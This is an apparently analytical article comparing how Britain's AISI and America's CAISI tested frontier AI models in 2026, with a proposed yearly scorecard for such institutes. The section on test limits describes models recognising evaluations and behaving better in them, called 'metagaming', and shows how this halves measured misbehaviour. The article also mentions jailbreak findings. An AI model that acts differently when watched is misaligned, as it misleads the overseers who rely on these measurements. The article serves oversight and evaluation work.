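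### AISI and CAISI in developers' reports

With each major model, developers publish a system card, a long report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The cards often name the outsiders who tested the model, so they offer a rough way to compare the two institutes. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had.

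OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has three sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment, its safeguards, and how easily people can monitor its reasoning, but no section heading names CAISI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card also has a section on AISI's safeguard tests, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes AISI's hacking tests.

The difference is more recent than it looks. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that both companies credited both institutes with finding previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI said at the time that it had taken no more than one business day to fix two flaws CAISI found in its ChatGPT agent. CAISI could therefore find flaws and get them fixed with a small staff and budget.

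### Who decided the releases of June and July 2026

CAISI had little to do with the year's most important American decisions about models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign users, and Anthropic took the models offline. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* gives two grounds for the order: a general concern about technologies essential to national security, and a disagreement over whether a jailbreak was a real danger. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-5.6* that the jailbreak was the request "fix this code", and argues that a model able to write secure code can do much of the work an attacker needs.

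CAISI exists to settle this kind of technical dispute. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, which it did at the start of July. Technical evidence also played some part. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists.

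OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through the same process. The Journal reported that the company first offered its strongest version only to customers the government had approved. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says it did so at the government's request. OpenAI published the system card on 9 July. Transformer describes CAISI's part in this decision, too, as peripheral.

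The Institute for Law & AI criticises the government for being caught by surprise in June and for improvising with powers designed for other purposes, without giving Anthropic due process. An effective oversight body would have given officials an agreed assessment before the launch. Chatham House adds that stopping models just before release does not slow the development of stronger ones.

AISI had no more say than CAISI. Britain asked for an exemption from the June order and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. AISI's findings have led developers to change safeguards, but no public evidence shows that either institute stopped or delayed a frontier release in 2026.

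### Why AISI gets more credit

Differences in money and staff could explain the gap, but only if CAISI was also somewhat unlucky. AISI has about six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, by Transformer's count. If credits in system cards were proportional to staff and AISI had nine credits, CAISI should have about three, and the chance of its having none would be roughly 5%. Size also doesn't explain why CAISI received credit in 2025.

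Access to models explains even less, since CAISI may now see more than AISI does. In May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic gave the model to comparable American organisations before its September release but not to AISI. It adds that this was the first major model a company had withheld from AISI before launch.

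A centre's standing in its own government fits the evidence better. AISI works with Britain's cyber security agency, AISI's chief technology officer also advised the prime minister, and its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister directly in late November. CAISI, by contrast, lost its director in April 2026 and its freedom to publish in June. A developer has less reason to advertise a centre's findings when that centre's government is sidelining it.

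Secrecy could produce the same pattern, though. CAISI may have found serious flaws and reported them through classified channels, so that no system card mentions them. Its work also includes Chinese models and voluntary standards, which American developers' cards would not cover. Outsiders cannot tell what role CAISI has in the government's secret testing framework, which the White House finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The developers also write the cards and decide whom to credit, and their own testers might have found a credited flaw a week later. The comparison is good evidence that AISI has visible effects and CAISI currently does not, but weak evidence about which has the better evaluators.

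### Limits of the tests

Any judgement of an oversight body depends on unreliable tests. Some become so easy that every model gets nearly full marks, and they can no longer show which model is safer. OpenAI built a harder set of requests for forbidden content because models had come close to perfect scores on the old one. All seven models in the GPT-5.6 card's comparison still scored at least 98.7% on the new set's requests about non-violent crime.

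Hard tests have the opposite problem, because each attempt is expensive and evaluators make only a few. AISI's simulated network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. With so few attempts, the true success rates could lie anywhere from about 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview and from 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5, so the results do not show which model is better at hacking. Nguyen and colleagues complain that evaluators often leave this uncertainty out of their results. AISI also cautions that its simulations lack active defenders (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

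Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about the test or its grading instead of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote down such reasoning more often than GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 60% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators would measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%, less than half the true rate.

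One remedy is to make the test look like ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and counted how often these replies broke its rules. When it checked the method on GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2. A forecast of 10 violations per 100,000 replies would typically mean a true figure between about 8 and 12. An oversight body could use this method only if it had access to real conversations, which raises privacy problems. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models.

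Even a sound test result goes out of date when the model changes. OpenAI changed some GPT-5.6 models within weeks of the July card and published a new assessment, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. Newer versions are not always safer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. A certificate should therefore name the exact version and its safeguards, and should lapse when the developer substantially changes either. The body must also be able to repeat the tests. Some headline results in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depend on internal methods or large computing budgets that outsiders lack, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

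### A yearly scorecard

An outside reviewer, such as a national audit office, could ask six questions each year. The thresholds below are matters of judgement, but the legislature should set them before the year begins so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. The last column applies them to AISI in 2026.

| Question | Threshold | AISI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it test frontier models before release? | At least 90% of major releases | Missed, with six of seven known releases (86%) |
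| Did its findings lead developers to change anything? | Public evidence from at least two developers | Met, at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Did it check the repairs? | At least 75% of serious flaws retested within 90 days | No public figure, and one known failure |
| Can the public see what it tested? | A complete list, no more than 60 days old | Missed, because it reports only on selected models |
| Did it test safely? | No unauthorised action against outsiders | Missed, in its hacking tests |
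| Did it retest models that changed? | At least 80% of substantial changes within 30 days | No public figure |

The seven releases are Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Fable 5 with Mythos 5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. With so few releases, a single refusal means missing the 90% threshold. If the reviewer counts a missing figure as a missed threshold, AISI meets one of the six thresholds. Counting missing figures this way gives the body a reason to publish them.

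That is a harsh score for what is probably the most capable government evaluator of AI. But the six results need different remedies. AISI cannot make Anthropic hand over a model, so only Parliament can fix the first miss. AISI could publish a list of its tests and its retesting figures within weeks, at little cost, and it has already begun to change how it runs hacking tests. If a reviewer reported only the total, ministers might cut the budget of a body that mostly needs a legal right of access. CAISI would be harder to score because it no longer publishes its findings.
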